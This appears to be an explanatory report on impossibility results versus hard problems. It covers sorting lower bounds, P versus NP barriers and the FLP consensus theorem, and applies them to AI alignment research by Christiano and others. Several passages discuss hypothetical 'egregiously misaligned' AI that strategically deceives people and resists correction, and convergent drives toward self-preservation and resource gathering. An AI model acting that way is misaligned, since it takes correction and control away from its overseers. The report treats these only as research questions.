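# Whether Alignment Problems Are Impossible or Only Hard, and How Impossibility Results Are Reframed

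## What makes a problem impossible rather than hard

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Under this definition, a system that tries can make mistakes and still be aligned, but one that works towards something else is misaligned, however capable it is.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave nearly this definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). His standard example of misalignment is a system that wants the world to contain many paperclips while people want to flourish. The definition is narrow on purpose. An assistant who buys someone apples, not knowing that they would have preferred oranges, is still aligned. Other definitions are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society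 as a whole, depending on the context.

The same report finds it unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems become more capable. Researchers have also proved that a few exactly stated versions of the problem have no solution. These two facts are easy to confuse because people express both as "we cannot solve it".

### What "we cannot solve it" can mean

A problem may be unsolved without anyone having shown that it has no solution. Repeated failure is weaker evidence of impossibility than it feels. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys what groups of communicating computers cannot do. In it, Lynch admits that her intuitions about whether something was possible had been wrong about half the time. In one case, she and her colleagues were trying to prove that *n* programs that use a single shared variable to take turns need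 about *n* different values in that variable. With fewer values, the programs could not even all record that they were present, so the claim looked safe. While working out why each attempted proof failed, they found an algorithm that needed only about *n*/2 values.

A problem is intractable when it is solvable in principle but the computation required grows too fast to be practical. Suppose a computer looks for the best order of some items by trying every order, a billion of them a second. Twenty items take about 77 years, and twenty-five take about 490 million. This rules out only that method, and a better one may exist. In January 1978, Scientific American's *The Efficiency of Algorithms* reported that all the known methods for some problems were too slow, and that nobody had proved there were no better ones. The Algorithms and Complexity Group's *Garey-Johnson Cartoon Updated* puts the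 number of basic problems in that state in the thousands. Michael Garey and David Johnson illustrated the predicament with a cartoon in their 1979 textbook on intractability. In the caption, reproduced in Coding Horror's *The Girl Who Proved P = NP*, an employee tells his boss, "I can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can all these famous people." So problems are often called "intractable" because there is good reason to suspect that no efficient method exists, not because anyone has proved it.

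These verdicts also usually concern the worst case, meaning that a method must work on every allowed input. The simplex algorithm, a method for planning problems such as dividing a budget among uses, takes exponentially long on its worst inputs but runs fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this difference using what they called smoothed analysis, which showed that the bad inputs are so isolated that a little random noise makes them easy.

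"Undecidable" is a narrower term for a yes-or-no question that no program can answer correctly for every input. The usual example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Faster computers and unlimited time do not help. Individual cases can still be easy, since a program that prints one word and exits clearly stops. The term appears in arguments about AI mainly because of Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

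An impossibility result is a proof that nothing can satisfy a given precise statement. Undecidability is one kind. Lynch also counts lower bounds, which are proofs that every solution requires at least a stated amount of time, data or communication. This report keeps the terms separate, because a problem can still be solvable when every solution needs a lot of resources. A barrier result is weaker still, because it proves only that a family of methods cannot settle a question and leaves the question open. Complexity theorists have proved three barrier results about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anyone with a new proof can test it against these barriers before spending years on it.

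### The four parts of a precise statement

An impossibility proof needs something exact to apply to. "Getting an AI system to try to do what people want" is an informal goal, meaning what people want from a solution before anyone has put it in exact terms. Nobody has settled what "trying" amounts to in a neural network, or what a person "wants" when the person is undecided. A theorem therefore cannot bear on alignment directly. It bears on some precise statement that stands in for alignment, and such a statement has four parts:

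- what the solver has to work with;
- what the solver may assume;
- which cases a solution must handle;
- what counts as success.

Lynch's account of one of the first such proofs in her field shows how much depends on getting these right. In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two programs that share a resource only one of them may use at a time. Edsger Dijkstra and others had already published a series of algorithms for this, but each solved a slightly different problem, which made them hard to compare. Cremers and Hibbard wanted to prove a small result about how many values a shared variable must be able to hold, and they first had to write the problem down. The solver gets one variable, which either program can read and rewrite in a single step. The solver may assume that a program does not stop halfway through its request and that whoever holds the resource eventually returns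 it. The solution has to handle requests at any moment. It succeeds if the two programs never use the resource together, the system keeps making progress and access is fair. Under those conditions two values are not enough, but three are. If access doesn't have to be fair, two are enough.

Small omissions from the problem statement would have ruined the exercise. If the holder never has to return the resource, the problem is trivially impossible. An algorithm that may prevent programs from making requests can trivially solve it by blocking them all. Alignment has a similar trivial solution, since a system that does nothing never works against anyone. A useful statement of the problem therefore also requires the aligned system to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as an unaligned one.

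### Sorting five items

Suppose a person has to put five different items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time, as with five unmarked weights and a balance.

Five items can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sets of results. Each order requires a different answer, so a method that always stops after six comparisons must get at least one order wrong. Seven comparisons allow 2⁷ = 128 sets of results, so seven is the smallest number that could be enough.

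The lecture notes *Comparison-based Lower Bounds for Sorting* prove the same bound as a game of twenty questions against an opponent who has not yet chosen the order. The opponent always gives whichever answer leaves more orders possible. Starting from 120 possible orders, at least 60 remain after one comparison, then 30, 15, 8, 4 and 2, so after six comparisons the sorter still cannot tell which order is right. The opponent is playing fairly because any remaining order is consistent with every answer, and a real list in that order would have led the method through the same steps.

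Seven comparisons are enough to sort five items. In *CMPSCI 250 Discussion #9*, a class exercise with solutions, Barrington (2007) first compares two pairs and then the two winners, which reduces the 120 possible orders to 15. Comparing the loser of that third comparison with the fifth item splits the 15 orders into groups of eight and seven, and three more comparisons determine the order. The counting argument does not always give the true minimum. For twelve items it gives 29 comparisons, but 30 are needed.

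Now take the list 5, 2, 7, 0, 4, an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 5*, and suppose that the sorter knows in advance that every item is a whole number from 0 to 7. Lay out eight slots with those numbers on them. Put each item in the slot that bears its number, which takes five steps, then walk along the slots and pick up whatever is there: 0, 2, 4, 5, 7. The list is in order, and at no point did the procedure compare two items. Counting sort is the version of this that keeps a tally in each slot, so that it can cope with repeated numbers. (The MIT code begins by searching for the largest item, which does take comparisons. Supplying the range beforehand removes that step.)

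The theorem about seven comparisons still holds, but it concerns methods that learn by comparing pairs, and counting sort uses the number itself as an address. Open Data Structures' *Counting Sort and Radix Sort* explains that the limit does not apply because looking up an address has as many possible outcomes as there are slots, here eight, whereas the counting argument relied on each step having two outcomes.

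| Part of the statement | Sorting by comparisons | Counting sort |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver has | Answers to "is this one larger than that one?" | The numbers themselves, which can serve as addresses |
| What the solver may assume | The items have an order | The items are whole numbers in a known, small range |
| Which cases a solution must handle | All 120 orders of five different items | Every list of five numbers in the range |
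| What counts as success | The items stand in order | The items stand in order |

The new method needs time and memory that grow with the size of the range as well as the length of the list. Sorting five numbers that could be anything below a billion would take a billion slots. Radix sort reduces this requirement by sorting on one group of digits at a time, but neither method works on five unmarked weights, which have no numbers to read.

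Some changes of premise gain almost nothing. *Comparison-based Lower Bounds for Sorting* shows that the bound stays nearly the same when a method needs only a good average rather than a good worst case, or when it can make random choices. Sorting five items still takes an average of at least six comparisons over all 120 possible orders. Changing what counts as success makes more difference. If the task is only to put the smaller half of a list before the larger half, the list 2, 1, 4, 3 has four acceptable arrangements instead of one. The counting argument then fails, and a method that first finds the middle value can finish in time proportional to the length of the list.

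### Reduction and the easiest version of a problem

Many impossibility results follow from older ones by reduction, which means turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another. For example, anyone who can sort a list can check it for duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbouring items. So if checking for duplicates requires many comparisons, sorting by comparisons must require nearly as many. But proving that sorting requires many comparisons would not prove that checking for duplicates does, because there might be a way to find duplicates without sorting.

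Reductions can also show that solving one problem would solve others. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* compares NP-complete problems to magic keys, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who borrows methods of argument from theoretical computer science, uses running to explain why an impossibility proof for an easy problem also covers harder versions. Anyone who can run a marathon can run 5 km, so proving that someone cannot run 5 km also proves that they cannot run a marathon, but not the reverse. An impossibility proof is therefore strongest when it holds for the easiest version of a problem, with the fewest demands and the most powerful tools. Lynch recommends rereading a finished proof and removing every requirement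 that the argument did not need. She notes that papers in her field often state the "same" problem twice, with more demands for the algorithm than for the impossibility result. Changing the problem does not avoid such a result if the new version keeps every demand of the easy version and offers no extra help.

Shimi applies the idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that strongly optimising a proxy for a goal tends to make the proxy diverge from the goal. For example, someone who puts on running shoes only to run, but then tries to maximise how often they put on shoes, will spend the day doing that instead of running. A common objection is that human values change, so there is no fixed goal for the proxy to miss. Shimi replies that a moving target is harder to hit than a fixed one, so the difficulty with a fixed goal carries over. He grants that this is open to debate, and whether it holds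 depends on which changes a method must handle. A method that must succeed however values change must also succeed when they stay fixed, so the reduction is immediate. But if the method only has to handle the ways human values actually change, the reduction fails. People get used to what they receive, so their values may shift towards what the method already provides, which could make them easier to satisfy than fixed values.

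Shimi reads two other well-known arguments in the same way. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of competence can go with almost any goal. Shimi treats it as a barrier to arguments that derive good goals from competence alone, which leaves open whether AI systems might turn out aligned for some other reason. The convergent subgoals argument holds that very many goals give a system reason to gather resources and preserve itself. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this, in which most variants of any given goal have this property if the environment has certain symmetries. Shimi compares the result with smoothed analysis, because goals without the property exist but are rare, and small changes to them introduce it. This suggests that the subgoals are hard to avoid but not that they are impossible to avoid, especially as designers do not pick goals at random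 and might manage to aim at the rare ones.

### Three questions for every reframing

Reframing means replacing a precise statement with another that serves the same informal goal and escapes the impossibility result. Engineers do it as a matter of course, because, as Lynch observes, their goals have some give in them. It is also an easy way to fool oneself, since almost any impossible problem has a solvable neighbour that nobody wanted solved. Three questions help to tell the cases apart:

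1. Which premise changed?
2. Would someone who wanted the original goal accept the result?
3. What is the remaining gap, that is, what would the original statement have guaranteed that the new one does not?

Counting sort is a successful reframing of an impossibility result. It changes what the solver has to work with and what it may assume. A teacher sorting exam marks between 0 and 100 gets exactly the sorted list she wanted. The method only works for items that come as small whole numbers, which doesn't matter to her but would rule it out for someone sorting unmarked weights.

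Requiring only that the smaller half come before the larger half changes what counts as success, because the order within each half no longer matters. A teacher can accept this if she only needs to know which pupils belong in the upper of two groups, but not if she has to publish a ranking. She can't determine which of the two she needs from a theorem about sorting.

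## The argument that clean problems are usually either solvable or provably impossible

Most alignment problems have neither a known solution nor a proof of impossibility, so researchers have to guess which they are more likely to find. Paul Christiano argues that the record of theoretical computer science can guide that guess. He made the argument in an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, and more carefully in his essay *My research methodology* (2021).

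### The steps of the argument

A clean problem is one that a person can state exactly and briefly, such as how many comparisons it takes to sort five items. Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. If someone writes down algorithm problems at random, many of them will be impossible.
2. People can solve many of the possible ones within a year of effort, and many of the rest within ten or a hundred years.
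3. So few problems are possible and yet take a huge effort, and the cleaner the problem, the rarer this is.
4. Aligning an AI system in the worst case resembles a clean problem.

If all four steps hold, people who work on worst-case alignment for long enough should either find a solution or understand clearly why there is none.

Christiano works on a worst-case version of the alignment problem. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a competitive training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, whatever neural networks learn in practice. His research alternates between proposing such methods and looking for such stories. He grants that the "real" alignment problem is messy and practical. The argument covers only the worst-case version because only that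 version looks to him like a theory problem.

### The probabilities he gave

In the 2019 interview, Christiano put the chance that people will solve the problem on paper, in advance, at one in three or better, meaning a solution so complete that it would need no additional engineering. He guessed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group much more pessimistic about alignment, would put the chance above zero but low. He also thought the odds were only about two to one that a non-trivial problem existed. He warned that all these numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

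In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible story about how it fails. The target had changed, so this doesn't update his earlier figure. He now expected that even a method that was very good on paper would need far more applied work than theory. For example, experiments would have to show whether the aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times as much. He expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the method, but not a proof of safety. In the same essay he gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

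He attributed his optimism largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and added that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. So the figures are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a set of comparable problems to calculate them from.

### Why a very hard problem might be an impossible one

Christiano told AI Impacts that if alignment turns out to be really hard, the more likely reason is that every clean statement of the problem is impossible to solve. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 clean problems have solutions and 40 do not, and that ten years of work solves 45 of the 60. Of the 55 problems left, 40 are impossible, so the impossible share has risen from 40% to 73%. If few solvable problems are very hard, then a long failure to solve a problem is evidence that it is impossible.

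The inference weakens if people have also been looking for impossibility proofs. Suppose they find proofs at the same rate as solutions, for 30 of the 40 impossible problems. Then 25 problems remain open, of which 10 are impossible, so the share is back at 40%. Ten years with neither a solution nor a proof would then be no evidence either way. How strongly failures in alignment suggest impossibility therefore depends on how hard people have tried to prove it impossible. Christiano would not infer much from early failures anyway, because in his experience researchers often get nowhere when they first try a problem and then solve it after ten years of effort.

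He expects that messier statements are sometimes less likely to be impossible, but more likely to require a great deal of work.

He also thought that it would not necessarily be damning if every clean statement of the problem proved impossible. There might be no perfectly scalable procedure, meaning one that takes any AI system, however sophisticated, and returns an equally sophisticated aligned one. A procedure could fall short of that and still work almost all the time. He would then want to know how large the gap is between the ideal and what people can do.

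It would be much worse to learn that nothing like current techniques can work and that any AI built by extending them will kill everyone. Even then Christiano saw some hope, because people don't want to build such a system, and a clear argument that trial and error cannot make it safe would help dissuade them. An argument that convinces only a few specialists would do much less good.

By 2021 he also counted a general explanation of why alignment fails as a success for his research. He thought a failed search would probably produce "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable. These could show which extra assumptions about the world a working method would need. The sorting theorem is similarly useful because it shows that a faster method has to do something other than compare items.

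### How often people settle clean problems

Christiano gave no count of random algorithm problems, but sorting suggests why most of them might be easy to settle. Suppose the problem is to sort twelve items with at most *k* comparisons. The counting argument rules out every *k* up to 28, and a known method works for every *k* from 30 upwards. Only 29 is difficult, and a computer search was needed to show that it is too few. Someone who picked *k* at random would probably get a problem that is easy to settle.

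However, researchers choose which version of a problem to study. They strengthen a problem until trivial answers no longer satisfy it, and they weaken it when it is obviously impossible. Both adjustments move it towards the boundary between solvable and impossible problems, where the difficult cases are. Alignment researchers strengthened their problem in this way when they required an aligned system to be competitive.

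Christiano himself named factoring as an exception. The task is very clean: split a whole number into primes, such as 91 into 7 × 13. Trying every possible divisor works, but for a 100-digit number it can take about 10⁵⁰ divisions, or 3 × 10³³ years at a billion a second. There are better methods, and in 2020 researchers used the best of them, the number field sieve, to factor a 250-digit number. But nobody has published a method for ordinary computers whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits, or proved that no such method exists. Christiano describes a "messy landscape" of many solutions, each a bit better than the last, with no jump from having no solution to having one. Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers in 1994, but the question remains open for ordinary computers.

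The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on factoring being slow. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had privately reported new weaknesses in current encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that it is unclear what the companies found. No AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, so the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates what the article reports.

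Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates what fraction of conjectures remain open after a given number of years. It uses conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and checks which were still open in 2020. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, mathematicians resolve about 6% of conjectures within ten years and about 45% within a hundred.

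This looks slower than Christiano's figures of one, ten and a hundred years. But a question that someone answers in a week rarely becomes a famous conjecture, so the list probably leaves out most of the easy ones. Bergal also warns that especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the typical wait look longer, and that old conjectures may be easier to remember if somebody solved them, which would make the wait look shorter.

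An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for a century has the same 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade as one posed yesterday. That is surprising, because easier conjectures should be resolved sooner, so the ones that stay open should be harder. Either difficulty varies less than it seems to, or the biases in the list hide the effect.

Selection also partly explains the good record of theoretical computer science, since academics, as Christiano notes, typically choose problems for their tractability. He and others chose alignment because they thought it was important, which is no reason to expect it to be tractable.

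AI systems settled many old problems in 2026, so decades of human failure are weaker evidence than they seemed a year earlier that a problem is impossible or would take centuries. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open that August and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom as difficult and significant. In the first official run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and four other models solved none. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The most famous verified result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude, and two independent groups of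 Lean experts confirmed the proof in November, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, passed automated checks, but no human mathematician had checked it at its release, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). OpenAI also claims to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on the speed of algorithms, but experts were only beginning to examine that claim when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) covered it. Decades of failure are still some evidence, because 51 of Bloom's 68 problems remained open. Successes also get more attention than failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "scattered successes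 among a big sea of unreported failures".

### Barrier results about P versus NP

P versus NP is another exception. Christiano allows that worst-case alignment could be as hard, but he thinks such problems are surprisingly rare and still worth working on. He points out that even P versus NP has produced "consolation prizes" that show why it is so hard to prove that problems are hard. The best known are three barrier results.

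Turing's proof about the halting problem used diagonalization, which constructs, for each program, a case that the program gets wrong. The argument involves running the programs but not examining how they work, so it still holds if every program gets access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Complexity theorists say that such an argument relativizes. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

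With the first oracle, solving a problem becomes as easy as checking a solution. The second is a secret list of strings of zeros and ones, and the problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length *n*. A program can confirm that a given string is on the list with one query, but finding one may require searching through 2ⁿ possibilities. For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, so a program limited to 400 queries leaves more than a million unchecked. Baker, Gill and Solovay fill in the list based on what each program does, much like the opponent in the sorting game. If the program answers "no", they add a string of that length that it never checked, and if it answers "yes", they leave all strings of that length out.

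A proof relativizes if it works unchanged whatever oracle the programs have. No such proof can show that P ≠ NP, because it would also apply with the first oracle, where the two classes are equal. Nor can a relativizing proof show that P = NP, because the classes differ with the second oracle.

**Natural proofs.** In the 1980s researchers tried to prove P ≠ NP by studying circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial. They proved results like this for restricted kinds of circuit by finding a property that a particular function has and that no function with small circuits of that kind has.

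Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich later noticed that the known proofs relied on properties with two more features. Most functions have the property, and a computer can test for it fairly quickly, given a complete table of the function's values. They called such proofs natural. A property like this can be used to distinguish random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers believe that no efficient test can distinguish certain functions with small circuits from random ones, and they know how to build such functions if, for example, factoring is hard enough. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits.

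This barrier depends on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard. If they are, one method of proving hardness, and so of proving P ≠ NP, cannot work. The barrier does not exclude other methods, and it does not affect attempts to prove P = NP.

**Algebrization.** By the early 1990s complexity theorists had a technique, arithmetization, that overcomes the relativization barrier. It represents true as 1 and false as 0, then replaces "*x* and *y*" with *x* × *y* and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. The arithmetic matches the logic on 0 and 1, but it also accepts other numbers, such as 2 or 5, and its values there provide extra ways to check a calculation.

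In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the idea of an oracle to cover arithmetization. They let programs query an arithmetic version of the oracle, which also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, and showed that most of the known results from arithmetization still hold in that setting. They then found some oracles that make P and NP equal and others that make them differ. So proofs that use only arithmetization and relativizing steps cannot settle whether P equals NP.

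None of the three barriers suggests that P versus NP has no answer. Either every problem with quickly checkable solutions has a fast algorithm or at least one does not, and the barriers are compatible with both. Each barrier applies only to certain kinds of proof, and mathematicians have others. Arithmetization avoids the first barrier, for example, and diagonalization is not natural in Razborov and Rudich's sense. Nobody has proved that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question, which would be a different and much stronger result.

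Christiano tries to find a single failure story that covers a whole family of alignment methods, which would be something like a barrier. Such a story would be a reason to abandon those methods, but it would not show that methods outside the family fail.

### Whether alignment is a clean problem

The argument is weakest where it moves from theory problems to alignment. Christiano himself calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" and says this is a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. Nobody has settled what makes a failure story plausible or which facts about the world a method may rely on, so two of the four parts of a precise statement, what counts as success and what the solver may assume, are still open.

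He replies that theory problems do not tend to get resolved because they are fully precise, and that researchers are working towards some precise problem even if they cannot state it yet. He says early researchers in modern cryptography worked in much the same way, telling stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually turning these into exact definitions. He concedes that a theorist who thinks an algorithm fails on a certain network can write the network down completely, whereas nobody can do that for a story about the world.

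The reply is more convincing about finding solutions than about proving impossibility. People can find a useful method before anyone has defined "useful" exactly, but without an exact statement of the problem, a failed search can produce only a hard case that nobody knows how to handle. Such cases sometimes turn out to be flawed. One of Christiano's involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating its physics in full detail. He then noticed that the computer would have to simulate itself, which is impossible, although the original difficulty returned in a more realistic version of the case.

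Exact statements also made it possible to verify the recent results in mathematics, because a computer can check a Lean proof only against a statement written in Lean. But even a verified answer may not be well understood. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Riemann proof, released 17 million lines of code before he had mastered the mathematics in them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

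Apart from the record of theory problems, Christiano is optimistic because egregious misalignment feels to him like an avoidable mistake, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. This would not satisfy Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the burden of proof on those who say people can control advanced AI. A commenter on *My research methodology* objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody can yet describe a way to avoid it that is detailed enough for a programmer to start coding.

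Christiano answered with a comparison to software. Suppose unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. Software may well allow this unless someone takes extensive precautions, but the failure is so different from what anyone wants that well-written code should be able to prevent it in every case. He did not expect the same of bridges. If someone asked him whether a bridge should stay up even in the worst case, he wrote, his first reaction would be to wonder why that would be possible.

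## Agreement between computers when one may fail

Christiano doubted that anyone should expect a bridge to stay up in the worst case. Researchers in distributed computing proved that no program can meet a worst-case requirement that seems much more modest, and engineers now run databases on programs that guarantee slightly less.

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts on three computers. For each transfer, all three must record it or all three must discard it, because otherwise the copies won't match. One computer may break down at any moment, and the other two should carry on. Computer scientists call this kind of task consensus.

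### The problem and the theorem

Each computer starts with a vote, say 1 for recording the transfer and 0 for discarding it. The computers then exchange messages according to a protocol, a set of rules for what to send and when to decide. Decisions are final. The protocol should have three properties:

- agreement: no two computers decide on different values;
- validity: if all the computers start with the same vote, they can only decide on that value;
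- termination: every computer that does not crash eventually decides.

Without validity, a protocol that discards every transfer would count as a solution.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol guarantees all three properties if messages can take any length of time to arrive and one computer may crash. In a deterministic protocol, a computer's memory and the message it receives determine what it does next. The result holds even if every message to a working computer eventually arrives, undamaged and exactly once, and a crashed computer stops instead of sending false messages.

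Two simple protocols show the difficulty. If each computer waits for all three votes and takes the majority, a single crash leaves the others waiting forever. If each waits for only two votes and treats a tie as 0, the computers can disagree. With votes 0, 1 and 1, one computer may receive a 0 and a 1 and decide 0, while another receives two 1s and decides 1. A time limit does not help, because a computer that misses it may just be slow and may already have decided.

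The theorem is strong because it covers a very easy version of the problem, in which only one computer has to decide and a computer can send a message to all the others in a single step. Lynch recounts in her 1989 survey that she and her colleagues added the single-step sending only after they had found the proof. They also weakened validity at that stage, requiring only that each of the two decisions be possible from some starting state. Harder tasks are therefore impossible too. For example, databases often require that any computer be able to force the others to discard a transaction, which Turek and Shasha describe as strictly harder than consensus in *The Many Faces of Consensus in Distributed Systems* (1992). Every protocol databases used for this seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow computer could hold up all the others indefinitely. The theorem implies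 that no redesign can remove this window under the same conditions.

### Why both outcomes can stay open forever

The proof starts by supposing that some protocol has all three properties. An opponent, the scheduler, chooses which computer acts next and which waiting message it receives. The scheduler may delay any message but must eventually deliver it. A situation is "open" if the scheduler could still bring about either decision, and "settled" if only one is still possible. The proof shows that the computers can start in an open situation and that the scheduler can keep it open forever.

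If computers A, B and C vote 000, they must decide 0, and if they vote 111, they must decide 1. The list 000, 001, 011, 111 goes from one to the other by changing one vote at a time. If all four starts were settled, the outcome would have to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere along the list. Suppose, for example, that it switches between 001 and 011, which differ only in B's vote. If B crashes before it sends anything, A and C have to decide without it. They have the same votes and exchange the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same decision. But one start allows only 0 and the other only 1, which is a contradiction, so at least one start is open.

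This step relies on the possibility of a crash. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* explains that if computers never failed, they could collect all the votes and look up the answer.

Next, suppose that the situation is open and a message *m* is waiting for A. The scheduler must eventually deliver *m*, and the proof shows that it can always do so without settling the outcome, perhaps after delivering other messages first. If it could not, *m* would settle the outcome whenever it arrived. Since both decisions are still possible, *m* would settle it on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. There would be a moment of each kind with only one other delivery, *m*′, between them. Say that delivering *m* just before *m*′ settles the outcome on 0, and delivering it just after settles it on 1.

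If *m*′ goes to B or C, the system ends up in the same state whether A receives *m* before or after the other computer receives *m*′. That state cannot be settled on both 0 and 1, so this case is impossible.

If *m*′ also goes to A, the order could matter, but only A has a record of it. Suppose A pauses before either message arrives. B and C have to decide without A, because it may have crashed. But A is only slow, and both messages are still waiting. If B and C decide 0, the scheduler then delivers *m*′ followed by *m*, which should settle the outcome on 1. If they decide 1, the scheduler delivers *m* alone, which should settle it on 0. A did nothing while B and C were deciding, so the messages affect A just as they would have earlier. Either way, B and C have already decided on the value that the delivered messages should rule out.

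So the scheduler can always deliver *m* and leave the outcome open. If it takes the computers in turn forever, delivering the oldest message waiting for each one in this way, every message arrives but no computer ever decides.

No computer crashes in this endless run either, but the argument depends on the possibility of a crash, because B and C must then be able to decide without A. It also depends on unlimited delay, which lets the scheduler hold a message back for as long as necessary and makes a slow computer look like a crashed one. Finally, it depends on determinism, because the scheduler has to predict what each delivery will do.

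Whether agreement is possible also depends on when computers crash. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that reaches agreement if more than half of the computers are running at the start and none of them crashes afterwards, even if nobody knows beforehand which ones are running. The computers exchange lists of whose messages they have received until they can all identify the same group, then apply a fixed rule to that group's votes.

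### Ben-Or's coin flips

Fischer and colleagues had released a first version of the theorem in September 1982. Within a year, Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, published a protocol that avoids it by letting the computers flip coins. For three computers, of which one may crash, each round of the protocol has three steps:

1. Each computer sends its vote to all three, including itself, and waits until it has received two votes.
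2. If the two votes are equal, it sends that value to all three as a proposal. Otherwise it sends a question mark.
3. It waits for two of these second messages. If both are proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If one is a proposal, it adopts that value as its vote for the next round. If neither is, it flips a fair coin to choose its next vote.

No computer ever waits for more than two messages of a kind, so one crash cannot block the others.

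Two computers can never propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs matching votes from two of the three computers. Any two such pairs share a computer, and that computer sent everyone the same vote. Suppose that A decides 1 because it received two proposals for 1. Every other computer waits for messages from two of the three computers, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts 1. In the next round all the votes are 1, and every computer that is still running decides 1. This argument does not depend on chance or on how long messages take.

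Luck affects only when the computers decide. Suppose the votes are 0, 1 and 1, and the scheduler arranges for each computer to receive one 0 and one 1. Every computer then sends a question mark and flips a coin. All three coins match in two of the eight possible outcomes, so there is a 1/4 chance that the computers have equal votes and decide in the next round. Otherwise the votes are split two to one again, and the scheduler can do the same again. The chance that ten such rounds all fail is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%. For fifty rounds it is less than one in a million.

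A hostile scheduler may be able to do better than this, because it can look at one computer's coin before it chooses what the next computer receives. Earlier proofs that the protocol terminates assumed either fewer crashes or a scheduler that could see less. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, proved termination with neither assumption. They group the rounds into pairs and show that, whatever the scheduler does, some combination of coin flips in each pair defeats it. With *n* computers, that combination has a probability of at least 1 in 2²ⁿ. For three computers this is 1 in 64, so a decision takes at most about 130 rounds on average.

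Aguilera and Toueg also found that the protocol breaks if the three computers share one coin, so that every flip in a given round gives the same result. Matching flips should make the protocol finish sooner, but once one computer has flipped, the scheduler can predict every later flip in that round, which it could not do with separate coins. It can hold one computer back until another has flipped, then steer the delayed computer towards the opposite value. If the votes start as 0, 1 and 1 and the first flip gives 0, which happens half the time, the scheduler can prevent a decision forever.

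Ben-Or's protocol changes two premises. The computers can flip coins whose results the scheduler cannot predict, and the protocol only has to terminate with probability 1. It could still run forever if the coins failed to match every time, but the probability of this is zero. Turek and Shasha note that randomised consensus protocols leave only their running time to chance, because a wrong decision would do too much harm in uses such as air traffic control.

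There is still no round by which the computers are certain to have decided. The wait can also become very long as computers are added. If 21 computers each flip a coin, the chance that all the coins match is about one in a million. Ben-Or showed that the average number of rounds stays constant as the system grows if the number of crashes is at most roughly the square root of the number of computers. More than half of the computers must also keep running. If two out of four could crash, the scheduler could delay all messages between one pair and the other, and each pair would have to decide by itself.

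### Assumptions about time and crashes

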